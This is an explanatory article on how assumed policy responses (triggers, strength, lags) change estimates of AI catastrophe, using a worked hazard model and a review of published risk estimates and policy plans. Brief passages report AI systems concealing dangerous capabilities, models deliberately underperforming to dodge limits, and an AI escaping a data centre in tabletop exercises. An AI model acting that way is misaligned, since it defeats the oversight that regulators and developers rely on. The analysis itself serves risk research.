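# How the assumed policy response to AI danger changes estimates of AI catastrophe

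## What a policy response function is and why risk estimates need one

Many researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. People in the field call this number p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as shorthand for a best guess, since there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The guess depends partly on how capable AI systems become, how soon, and whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. It also depends on how people respond. Governments may restrict AI development once it looks dangerous, and developers may slow down or add safeguards on their own. These responses can change the estimate a great deal. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk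 of an AI takeover anywhere from 7 to 75 percent, depending on how much political will there is to prevent one.

A *policy response function* is the rule in a model that sets how strongly regulation or developer caution acts, given measured capability, incidents or perceived risk. Forecasters who don't state one still assume one. They assume no response if the danger in their forecast grows along a set curve whatever happens, and a fixed response if today's laws and safety practices stay in place however bad things get. Either could turn out right, but both are assumptions about politics, and readers can't see them in the final number.

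A reader's comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil contrasts AI risk with asteroid risk. An estimate of extinction risk from asteroids can leave people out, because asteroids move regardless of what people do. An estimate that includes people is lower, since humanity would presumably try to deflect a large asteroid. An estimate of AI risk can't leave people out, because companies' decisions create the danger.

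Epidemiologists had the same problem with COVID-19, where forecasts can be checked against what happened. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, compared 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models. They then built a deliberately simple model in which people take more precautions as the perceived risk of death rises and relax as it falls. With this feedback, the model beat the median of all the forecasts. Without it, the model did significantly worse than the median and worse than most of the individual models. Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023), in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, found only one death-forecasting model that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse. The other modellers either ignored behaviour or treated it as an external input. In Jadbabaie and colleagues' own model, zero response means plain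 exponential growth. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* says real epidemics seldom sustain such growth, probably because people and governments react.

COVID-19 is a favourable case, though, because deaths gave everyone a regular signal and later waves gave societies a chance to correct their mistakes. Simulations in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* suggest that even with a sound model and enough disease data, a society's response is hard to estimate before the first wave, because the reaction has barely started. An irreversible AI catastrophe would leave no later chance to estimate the response or correct mistakes. So although the pandemic is good evidence that a long-range forecast needs a response function, it is weak evidence about which one to use for AI.

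### Hazard and probability

For a response to act month by month, the model needs a measure of danger month by month. That measure is the *hazard*: the chance, per month, of the catastrophe striking at a given moment if the world has avoided it until then. Hazard added up over a period is the *cumulative hazard*, written $H$, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

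The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of survival in each period. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the world gets through one month with probability 0.99 and through twelve with probability of about 0.89. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI, uses this example, in which the cumulative hazard for the year is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The two numbers are close only when the cumulative hazard is low. A hazard of 0.2 a month adds up to 2.4 over a year, which can't be a probability, while the formula gives 91 percent.

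The conversion matters because a response acts on the hazard directly and on the probability only indirectly. If a forecaster starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, halving the hazard throughout lowers the probability to 50 percent, a reduction of only a third. If the forecaster starts from 11 percent, the same halving lowers it to just under 6 percent, a reduction of almost half. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how much a response reduces the hazard but disagree on how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe.

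### The shape of a response

Write $R$ for the share of the hazard that a response removes at a given moment, so that a hazard of $\lambda_0$ falls to $\lambda_0(1-R)$. Write $x$ for the signal that people react to. Three numbers then do most of the work:

- The *trigger*, $c$, is the level of capability, risk or harm at which the response begins.
- The *maximum strength*, $m$, is the largest share of the hazard that the response can remove once fully in force.
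- The *lag*, $\tau$, is the time between the signal that calls for a response and the moment the response takes effect.

| Shape | What happens as the signal grows | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step response | Nothing below the trigger, full response above it | $R = 0$ if $x < c$; $R = m$ if $x \ge c$ |
| Linear response | Grows in proportion to the signal's excess over the trigger, up to the maximum | $R = b(x-c)$ above $c$, until $R = m$ |
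| Saturating response | Grows at first, then levels off | $R = m\,\dfrac{x-c}{(x-c)+d}$ above $c$ |
| Delayed response | Any of the other shapes, acting on an old signal | $R(t)$ computed from $x(t-\tau)$ |

The linear and saturating shapes each need one more number to set their steepness. This is the slope $b$ for the linear shape and, for the saturating shape, the distance $d$ past the trigger at which the response reaches half its maximum. With a lag of zero, the delayed response is identical to the shape it is based on.

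Real models contain all of these. One of the COVID-19 models that Rahmandad and colleagues reviewed used a step response with an explicit trigger, switching policy on and off when projected deaths crossed 8 per million people per day. Their own formula multiplies transmission by $1/(1+\alpha f')^{\gamma}$, where $f'$ is the recent death rate as people perceive it, with a lag, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the reaction. This is a saturating response with no trigger and no ceiling short of stopping transmission altogether, which is a generous assumption about how strong a response can be. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Its regulator has low, medium and high responses, which begin at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, so the function looks like a staircase. The simulated audits are advisory and cannot block deployment,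 which probably keeps the maximum strength of the response low however promptly the regulator acts.

In all these shapes, the response never weakens as danger increases. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a system for monitoring and regulating AI risk, treats this as a property that designers have to build in, because a policy learned from data may lack it.

AI developers have written step responses for themselves, called *if-then commitments*. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. The trigger is often less clear than the response. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' published capability thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have trouble verifying that a model has crossed one.

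The formulas also do not specify what happens when the signal falls again. A *ratchet* is a response that can tighten but does not loosen. *Hysteresis* means that a response switches on and off at different levels. For example, a rule might take effect at ten incidents a year and lapse only below four. A response can also tighten and loosen at different speeds. Rahmandad and colleagues gave their model separate lags for rising and falling risk, in case people adopt precautions faster than they drop them.

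How much a lag of a given length matters depends on how fast the technology improves. The *capability doubling time* is the time a chosen measure of AI capability takes to double. If that time is four months, capability doubles three times in the year a law takes to come into force, so the law first applies to systems eight times as capable, on that measure, as the ones that prompted it.

The signal regulators see, such as test scores, incident counts or public worry, can differ from the hazard, which depends on what AI systems can and would do. For instance, systems might conceal dangerous capabilities, a possibility that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises, or companies might deliberately make their models underperform to avoid tighter limits, as the nonprofit AI Futures Project warns in *How to pace the US frontier*.

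### Lowering the hazard or slowing capability

So far $R$ has simply removed a share of the hazard. In practice a response can do two quite different things. It can make AI of a given capability less dangerous, or it can make capability grow more slowly. Gan's hazard formula keeps them apart:

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the most advanced model and $\dot F$ is its growth rate. $h(F)$ is the *holding hazard*, the danger per month from having a model of that capability in the world. $k(F)$ is the *advancing hazard*, the danger from each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. (Gan calls these state hazard and step hazard, but "step hazard" is too easy to confuse with a step response.) $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which scales down both hazards.

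Safety research and better safeguards lower the hazard at a given capability. A pause or a cap on computing power lowers $\dot F$. It is tempting to treat the second as a weaker form of the first, but slowing down on its own can make things worse. Over a fixed stretch of capability, the total advancing hazard is the same at any speed, while a slower path adds months of holding hazard. Suppose the world crosses some stretch in 12 months, with a holding hazard of 0.02 a month and advancing hazard that totals 0.30. The cumulative hazard is 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe is 42 percent. Taking 24 months instead raises it to 54 percent. If research in the extra time halves the hazard throughout, the probability falls to 32 percent. (These numbers are invented; only the direction matters.)

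So the case for slowing depends largely on what people do with the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two uses for it, learning about the risks and reducing them. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The end date of the forecast also matters. A slowdown that delays dangerous systems until after 2035 lowers an estimate of catastrophe "by 2035", but the delay alone does not lower an estimate that covers the whole period until AI reaches some level of capability.

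*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes changing which capabilities exist and spread from reducing the harm caused by capabilities that are already available. It compares the two to mitigation and adaptation in climate policy. Its distinction differs from Gan's in how it treats safeguards such as output filters. The paper groups them with the measures that change capabilities, while in Gan's formula a filter lowers the hazard and leaves $F$ unchanged.

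### What people will do and what they should do

Legislatures, government agencies and developers can all respond, and in the United States all three were active in 2026. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that Congress was considering several bills, including a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In June the Commerce Department forced the developer Anthropic to take two models offline, and one later returned in limited form with added safeguards. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI also said they had halted development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. Each of these actors has its own trigger, strength and lag, so a single response function for all of society is a simplification.

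A more serious difficulty is that much of the writing on AI policy mixes predictions of what these actors will do with proposals for what they should do. The AI Futures Project has published both. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. On the scenario's website, the group says major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, but that extreme moves are possible after that, which amounts to a response function with a late trigger. In *AI 2040*, published in 2026, the US and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

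Some documents both propose a policy response and predict how people will respond. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing AI development aggressively from roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. It also warns of a lag, since AI may already have passed more dangerous points by the time people agree that it has reached this one. The think tank IFP, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, recommends preparing now, partly because it sees a risk that political backlash will produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. A companion article, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and acting if AI crosses one. That is a step response, but proposing it does not mean that anyone has adopted it.

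Gan states explicitly that the model shows what a rule achieves if the developer follows it, but not whether the developer will. A risk estimate that assumes a proposed policy response is conditional in the same way. Suppose a rule would cut the probability of catastrophe from 60 to 10 percent, and there is a 30 percent chance that governments adopt it and developers comply. The forecast is then 45 percent, and it would be a mistake to quote either 10 or 60 percent instead.

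### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has watched a society respond to an approaching AI catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect. Calculation shows how much an estimate changes when the assumed response changes, but not which response to expect. Experts' estimates include mostly unstated expectations about politics. Economists have models of how much safety a richer society would choose to buy, and simulations like Gan's test particular response rules. Feedback theory, from engineering, covers controls that act late, and laboratory games show how groups behave when a disaster threshold is near. Statistics on past policy, the dates of actual laws, and records of company commitments are the closest we have to observations of real responses, though mostly to smaller or slower dangers. To deal with the remaining uncertainty, *global sensitivity analysis* varies all of a model's uncertain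 inputs together to measure how much of the spread in its output each one causes, and decision analysis helps people choose what to do when nobody knows which response function is right.

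## One small model with four response shapes

The small model below shows how much the assumed response can change an estimate. It is an original illustration, not a forecast. Its numbers are invented, and readers can check the arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

Suppose the hazard doubles every 6 months for 36 months, and that without any response it adds up to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The probability of catastrophe is then exactly 50 percent. If the hazard starts at $a$ per month, the cumulative hazard up to month $t$ is

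$$H(t) = \int_0^t a\,2^{s/6}\,ds = \frac{6a}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/6}-1\right).$$

Dividing by the total, $H(36)$, gives the share of the hazard that falls before month $t$:

$$S(t) = \frac{2^{t/6}-1}{63}.$$

For the total to equal $\ln 2$, $a$ has to be about 0.0013 a month, and the hazard reaches 64 times that, about 0.081, by month 36. Most of the danger therefore comes late, with only a ninth of it in the first 18 months and slightly more than half in the last six.

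The response removes up to 90 percent of the hazard at any moment and leaves capability to run on as before. Write $q$ for the share of the whole 36-month hazard that it removes. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$P = 1 - 2^{-(1-q)},$$

and the only work left is to find $q$ for each shape. To keep the comparison fair, every shape passes half its maximum strength at month 18. For the step response, that is the month of the jump.

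### The three shapes without a lag

The **step** response removes none of the hazard before month 18 and 90 percent of it afterwards. Eight ninths of the hazard falls after month 18, so $q = 0.9 \times 8/9 = 0.8$, and the probability of catastrophe is 12.9 percent.

The **linear** response grows steadily from zero at the start to full strength at month 36, following $R = 0.9\,t/36$. The hazard-weighted average date of the danger is month 27.9, which gives $q = 0.698$ and a probability of 18.9 percent.

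**Saturating.** This response reacts to the level of the hazard. Let $z = 2^{t/6}$ be the hazard as a multiple of its starting value, so that $z$ runs from 1 to 64 and equals 8 at month 18. The response is $R = 0.9\,z/(z+8)$. Since $S(t)$ is just $(z-1)/63$, the danger is spread evenly over $z$, and

$$q = \frac{0.9}{63}\int_1^{64}\frac{z}{z+8}\,dz = 0.9\left(1-\frac{8\ln 8}{63}\right) = 0.662.$$

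The probability is 20.9 percent.

The step response does best, even though it does nothing for the first half of the period, because little of the danger falls in that half. At month 30, when half the danger is still to come, the step response removes 90 percent of the hazard, the linear response 75 percent and the saturating response 72 percent.

The result also depends on which signal the response follows. The linear response above is linear in time, which here means linear in the number of doublings so far. A response that is linear in the hazard level, with half strength still at month 18, reaches its maximum by month 24. It gives 13.0 percent, which is almost the same as the step and differs from the first linear response by about 6 points. A forecaster who writes "regulation tightens in proportion to risk" therefore still has to say whether people react to the risk itself or to something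 like its logarithm, such as a capability index that gains one point per doubling.

### Responses in tiers

Actual rules often have several steps. *CENTRY*, published in November 2026, includes a worked example of one, for an AI assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A monitoring system rates the risk from the assistant's data sources between 0 and 1. Up to a rating of 0.3 it changes nothing. Between 0.3 and 0.90 it switches off a poorly documented source and requires an approved one. Above 0.90 it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence. In the example the rating is 0.977, so the strictest tier applies, and the system predicts that the rating will then fall to about 0.02. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

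*CENTRY* also proves that, under a policy of this kind, a higher estimated risk never leads to a weaker tier. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from ordering the tiers by strength and giving each one a higher threshold than the last. The theorem covers only *estimated* risk, so it still holds when the estimate falls while the real danger rises, even though the policy then relaxes at the wrong time. The system also regulates one deployed product, so only the structure of its rule carries over to a whole society.

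In the small model, a two-tier response that removes 45 percent of the hazard from month 12 and 90 percent from month 24 gives an estimate of 14.7 percent, between those for the step and linear responses.

### Adding a lag

That leaves the delayed response. The table shows the probability of catastrophe, in percent, for four lags.

| Lag | Step | Linear in time | Saturating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
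| None | 12.9 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| 6 months | 19.6 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| 12 months | 31.4 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| 18 months | 50.0 | 39.9 | 39.3 |

(The saturating column needs a hazard level from before month 0, and the calculation extends the same curve backwards to get one. Gan does likewise for a rule that makes AI companies do their research with older models. If the response were instead zero until the lag had passed, the 12-month figure would be 33.6 rather than 33.5.)

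With a 12-month lag, the choice among the three shapes hardly matters. The gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.5, while the lag itself adds between 12.6 and 18.5 points. A forecaster who expects a year's delay should probably spend more effort on the lag than on the shape of the response.

Longer lags don't steadily bring the shapes closer together. The step gets worse faster than the others as the lag grows, and at around 12 months it is about to become worse than them. With an 18-month lag, the step arrives exactly as the period ends and achieves nothing, while the gradual responses have had some effect by then. With much longer lags, the results for every shape approach 50 percent and the differences fade for good. The two-tier response is also an exception at 12 months, with a result of 36.6 percent, because its upper tier arrives at month 36, too late to help.

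For a step response, the formula shows exactly what a lag does. With trigger month $c$, lag $\tau$ and maximum strength $m$,

$$q = m\left[1 - S(c+\tau)\right].$$

The trigger and the lag affect the estimate only through their sum. A trigger at month 18 with a 12-month lag and a trigger at month 30 with no lag both give 31.4 percent. So a forecaster who expects an early alarm followed by slow legislation can reach the same number as one who expects a very late alarm followed by emergency powers, even if they disagree about almost everything in the politics. A government that can't legislate faster can also compensate by acting on an earlier sign, if there is one. The equivalence depends on the signal only rising. If the signal can fall back below the trigger, a lagged response also switches off late, and a later trigger no longer reproduces it.

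Part of any lag is the time it takes to notice a rise in risk. *CENTRY* splits the time from the start of the rise to its containment into detection and regulation, and gives an upper bound on each. The bound on the expected detection delay is the gap between the monitor's estimate and the new risk level, divided by the estimate's guaranteed progress toward that level per monitoring cycle after subtracting noise. However, the proof assumes that the monitor knows when the shift has happened and uses the correct new value from then on, and finding these out is much of the problem for regulators watching frontier AI.

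### Lags count in doublings

In the table, the effect of a lag depends on how many times the hazard doubles during it, and the hazard doubles twice in 12 months. If the same six doublings took 18 months instead of 36, with the trigger again halfway, at month 9, a 6-month lag would contain two doublings and give 31.4 percent, the same as a 12-month lag in the slower version. If the six doublings took six years, a 12-month lag would contain only one and give 19.6 percent.

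The hazard rises much faster in Gan's scenario than in the small model. At full speed, it goes from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month in 18 months, about eight doublings, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A step response that removed 90 percent of the hazard from the start of those three months would lower Gan's probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 36 percent. A three-month lag would eliminate that reduction. Few laws take effect within three months, so on a hazard path like Gan's, the trigger would have to come long before the danger is visible in the hazard itself.

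Nobody has measured how fast the hazard doubles, but there are data on the nearest substitute, capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the AI-testing organisation METR, tracks the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fits these time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That supports steady doubling as a starting assumption for capability, but the step from capability to hazard is still a guess.

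The doubling time seems to be the more reliable part of these data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed them to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

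An error of that kind changes when a response function triggers. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if hazard grew in proportion to the time horizon, a rule meant to take effect at month 18 of the small model could take effect about seven months early or late. The probability of catastrophe would then be anywhere from 9.0 to 21.5 percent. Measurement may also be getting worse. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks behind these figures, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

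### Changing one number at a time

Take the step response without a lag, and change either its trigger or its maximum strength.

| What changes | Value | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Month 12 | 9.4 percent |
| | Month 18 | 12.9 percent |
| | Month 24 | 19.6 percent |
| | Month 30 | 31.4 percent |
| Maximum strength | 0.5 | 32.0 percent |
| | 0.9 | 12.9 percent |
| | 0.99 | 8.0 percent |

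Each six-month delay in the trigger raises the estimate by more than the one before, first by 3.5 percentage points, then by 6.7, then by 11.8. A further six months would add 18.6 points and bring the estimate back to 50 percent.

By contrast, strengthening the response helps most when it is weak. Raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 19 points. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the hazard that gets past the response by a factor of ten, but lowers the probability by only 5 points, because most of the remaining risk comes from before month 18 and a later response can't prevent it. Even a perfect response starting at month 18 would leave a 7.4 percent chance of catastrophe.

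The effect of the response's strength also depends on when the response is triggered. With the trigger at month 30, raising the strength from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the estimate only from 31.4 to 29.1 percent. A forecaster who tested strength only with a late trigger might conclude that strength beyond 0.9 hardly matters, which is true only for late responses. Global sensitivity analysis is designed partly to detect such interactions.

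### What would overturn these results

Nearly everything above depends on the hazard rising steeply and late. The next table keeps the total risk without a response at 50 percent but changes when the danger comes. In the last row, the hazard starts high and halves every six months.

| Hazard over the 36 months | Step, no lag | Step, 12-month lag | Linear, no lag | Linear, 12-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
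| Doubles every 6 months | 12.9 | 31.4 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| Flat | 31.7 | 44.5 | 31.7 | 42.6 |
| Halves every 6 months | 46.4 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 |

With a flat hazard, the step and linear responses give the same result when there is no lag. A month of lag adds the same danger whenever it comes, so the effect of a lag again depends on its length in months. The saturating response hardly makes sense here, since it reacts to the hazard level, which never changes.

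If the danger comes early, the linear response gives a lower estimate than the step, and a 12-month lag adds only about 3 points to the step's result because the response was already too late. A step response in force from the first day would bring the estimate down to 6.7 percent. Danger could come early if safety research later improves faster than capability grows, since the first very capable systems might then be the most dangerous. A forecaster who expects early danger should care much more about the safeguards in place at the start than about how quickly governments can react later.

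The danger could also come almost entirely at one level of capability. In that case the estimate depends on whether the response takes effect just before or just after that level, and the model's smooth curves estimate the risk poorly.

The other assumption that strongly affects the result is that the response does not change AI capability. Suppose instead that from month 18 the response only slows AI development, so that the hazard doubles every 12 months rather than every 6. The probability of catastrophe within 36 months falls from 50 to 32.9 percent. But the hazard still reaches its original month-36 level by month 54, and by then the probability of catastrophe is 73.0 percent. This calculation treats all the danger as holding hazard and assumes that nobody learns anything useful in the extra time, which is surely too pessimistic. It also ignores that slower growth makes any later lag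 less harmful, because the hazard doubles less often. Simulations in which the response affects capability can include both effects.

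## Expert estimates that fold society's response into one number

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are judgements in which an expert considers how AI might develop and how people might respond, then gives one probability. Axios reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That figure could describe a world where governments do nothing, or one where they try to restrict AI and fail.

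A second-hand list in EA Crux Project's *Misaligned Catastrophe* gives estimates from about 0 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), both dated 2024. Some experts give no number. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Experts' policy preferences don't show what political response they expect either. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, but they may not expect that to happen.

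Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures. Even the conditions that experts state can easily get lost when others repeat their estimates. Shendruk changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". If the risk is the same each year, a 10 percent risk over ten years would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

### Carlsmith's premises

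*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the most influential attempt to show how such an estimate is reached. Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
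| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
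| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Society's response enters mainly through the fifth premise, where he considers whether people would correct the problem after warning signs. He puts the chance of permanent human disempowerment at 40 percent even after AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, so he thinks humanity would more likely than not avoid it. Policy is only part of the reason, since AI systems might also fail to take over because they compete with each other or aren't capable enough.

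If correction always failed, the fifth premise would be 100 percent and the total 12.8 percent. Setting the fifth premise at 70 percent gives a total of 9.0 percent, and setting it at 10 percent gives 1.3 percent. Forecasters who disagree only about correction can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of ten. Policy can also affect earlier premises. A ban might delay the technology past 2070, liability law might weaken the incentive to deploy it, and mandatory testing might catch dangerous systems before they do a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who expects strong government action might therefore lower four of the six premises, and a reader would have trouble telling why.

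In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent, without publishing new probabilities for the separate premises. Raising either the third or the fifth premise from 40 to 78 percent would be enough to reach 10 percent. Raising the third would mean that safe AI is harder to build than Carlsmith had thought, while raising the fifth would mean that society is worse at correcting its mistakes. The two changes produce the same total but have quite different implications for policy.

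### Ord's allowance for a response

Toby Ord, also a philosopher, was more explicit about the response he assumed but gave fewer numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, and the chance from all causes at about one in six. Ord explains that these estimates allow for people taking the risks more seriously as the risks grow, and that his estimates would have been substantially higher under business as usual.

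Ord indicates how much higher the risk would be under business as usual, but only for all risks together. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette. We were heading for a game with two bullets in the six chambers, but will probably remove one before pulling the trigger, and with enough effort might remove the other as well. Going from two bullets to one lowers the probability from 33 to 17 percent and the cumulative hazard from 0.41 to 0.18, so the expected response removes about 55 percent of the hazard. If the same share applied to AI, which Ord doesn't claim, his estimate of one in ten would correspond to about 21 percent under business as usual.

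Ord's one in ten already accounts for some new regulation, so subtracting the benefit of new regulation from it would count part of that benefit twice. The same error occurs when the figure is used as the starting hazard in a model with its own response function.

### Estimates for each level of response

A better approach is to give a separate estimate for each response. Greenblatt does this for different plans, with estimates ranging from 7 to 75 percent. The low end requires a very strong response, because the best plan has about 95 percent less cumulative hazard than the worst. That reduction is larger than the 90 percent maximum in the small model above.

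The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also has a set of lettered plans, for a US president taking office in 2029. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, describes them:

- Plan D is to do nothing, and the companies race.
- Plan C adds modest safeguards, which can delay AI by no more than a few months because the US still wants to beat China.
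- Plan B is like Plan C, but the US also sabotages Chinese AI to gain time.
- Plan A is a verified deal with China to slow down for about a decade.
- Plan S shuts everything down.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A, and considers loss of control more likely than not in a race like today's. The scenario's authors give Plan A or something similar a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. (The AI Futures Project has also published a worked example for US regulation alone, in which the risk falls from 75 to around 40 percent.)

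These figures are enough for a rough overall estimate. Suppose the risk without Plan A is 60 percent, which is one reading of "more likely than not", and treat losing control as a total catastrophe. With a 5 percent chance of Plan A the overall risk is 57.8 percent, and with a 20 percent chance it is 51.0 percent. Making Plan A four times as likely lowers the total by less than 7 points, although adopting it would lower the risk by 45. The two totals are close because the authors don't expect Plan A to happen, but somebody who saw only the totals might conclude that policy hardly matters.

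The chance of adoption may also be the least stable of these inputs. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of that chance by early August, about a month after the plan came out.

The group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, which give some idea of the response it expects. Most start a few months before AI automates AI research, and participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Kokotajlo reports that leaders often let the situation get out of hand, then reverse course after a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and cooperate to shut AI down, usually too late. This is a step response with high maximum strength and a trigger close to the catastrophe. In about ten other games, the US and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A before play began, and the outcomes were much better on average.

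The exercises are weak evidence of what real governments would do. The participant playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are misaligned, and that choice largely determines how the exercise ends. Some of the exercises were also research for the group's own *AI 2027* scenario. The exercises are better evidence of what people who think about these scenarios expect governments to do.

Even separate estimates for each plan leave out a lot, including how long the plan lasts. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues that a longer slowdown lowers the risk from AI but allows more time for disasters that AI could help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Eventually the delay does more harm than good, which Alexander guesses would take decades rather than centuries. He expects other problems sooner, because the deal could collapse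 or a country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI. The 15 percent estimate is for a slowdown of about a decade, so a two-year or fifty-year slowdown would need its own estimate.

One plan can also lead to another. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes both Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Greenblatt. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. On that view, much of Plan A's value is that it could make a stronger response possible. Greenblatt thinks the plan isn't likely to happen but that partial or badly executed versions would still help. If so, the risk changes gradually between the plans, and dividing responses into five plans captures that change only roughly.

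### When fast progress defeats the response

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the slow one, AI becomes dangerous with probability 0.1 and society's response fails with probability 0.1. In the fast one, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. A forecaster who works with averages has a danger of 0.35 and a failure rate of 0.40, and multiplies them to get 14 percent. The true figure is

$$\tfrac12(0.1\times0.1)+\tfrac12(0.6\times0.7)=0.215,$$

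or 21.5 percent. Writing $D$ for the danger and $F$ for the chance that the response fails, the general rule is

$$E[DF]=E[D]\,E[F]+\mathrm{Cov}(D,F),$$

and the missing 7.5 points are the covariance. Fast progress makes AI more dangerous and gives governments less time, so the two failures tend to happen together.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. If the failure rates are swapped, the response fails only 10 percent of the time in the dangerous world, perhaps because frightening progress provokes emergency laws, and the true figure is 6.5 percent. Whether the product of the averages is too high or too low depends on whether danger mostly prompts the response or mostly develops too fast for it, and a single average failure rate doesn't show which.

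Carlsmith's method avoids the error in principle, because each premise assumes the earlier ones. If AI has become dangerous, the world is probably the fast one, and the chance that the response fails is 0.215/0.35, or 61 percent. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.61 gives the right answer. In practice, it takes discipline to imagine only the worlds in which all the earlier premises came true, and forecasters can easily answer from a general impression of how well governments cope, which in this example would give a 40 percent chance of failure.

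The total also doesn't show where a better response would help most. Halving the failure rate in the fast world lowers the risk from 21.5 to 11.0 percent, while halving it in the slow world lowers the risk only to 21.3 percent.

### Changing the structure of the estimate

In an essay for a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, Froolow, who has taught modelling in health economics, tested how much a model's structure affects its estimate of AI risk. Froolow filled a Carlsmith-like model with answers from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, and it gave a 9.8 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. A second model used the same survey, but its outcome depended on which events happened first. An AI catastrophe could no longer happen once researchers had completely solved alignment or an unrelated disaster had struck. This model gave 6.7 percent, about a third less.

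The probabilities stayed at their survey averages in both models, so the difference came from the timing. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, which suggests that the solution comes just too late. But about 20 percent of respondents expected the solution first, and sampling individual answers lets those cases count. Some of the probability moved to other disasters, such as totalitarian rule, so humanity as a whole is not a third safer. (Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a sister essay about uncertain inputs, arrives at 1.6 percent.)

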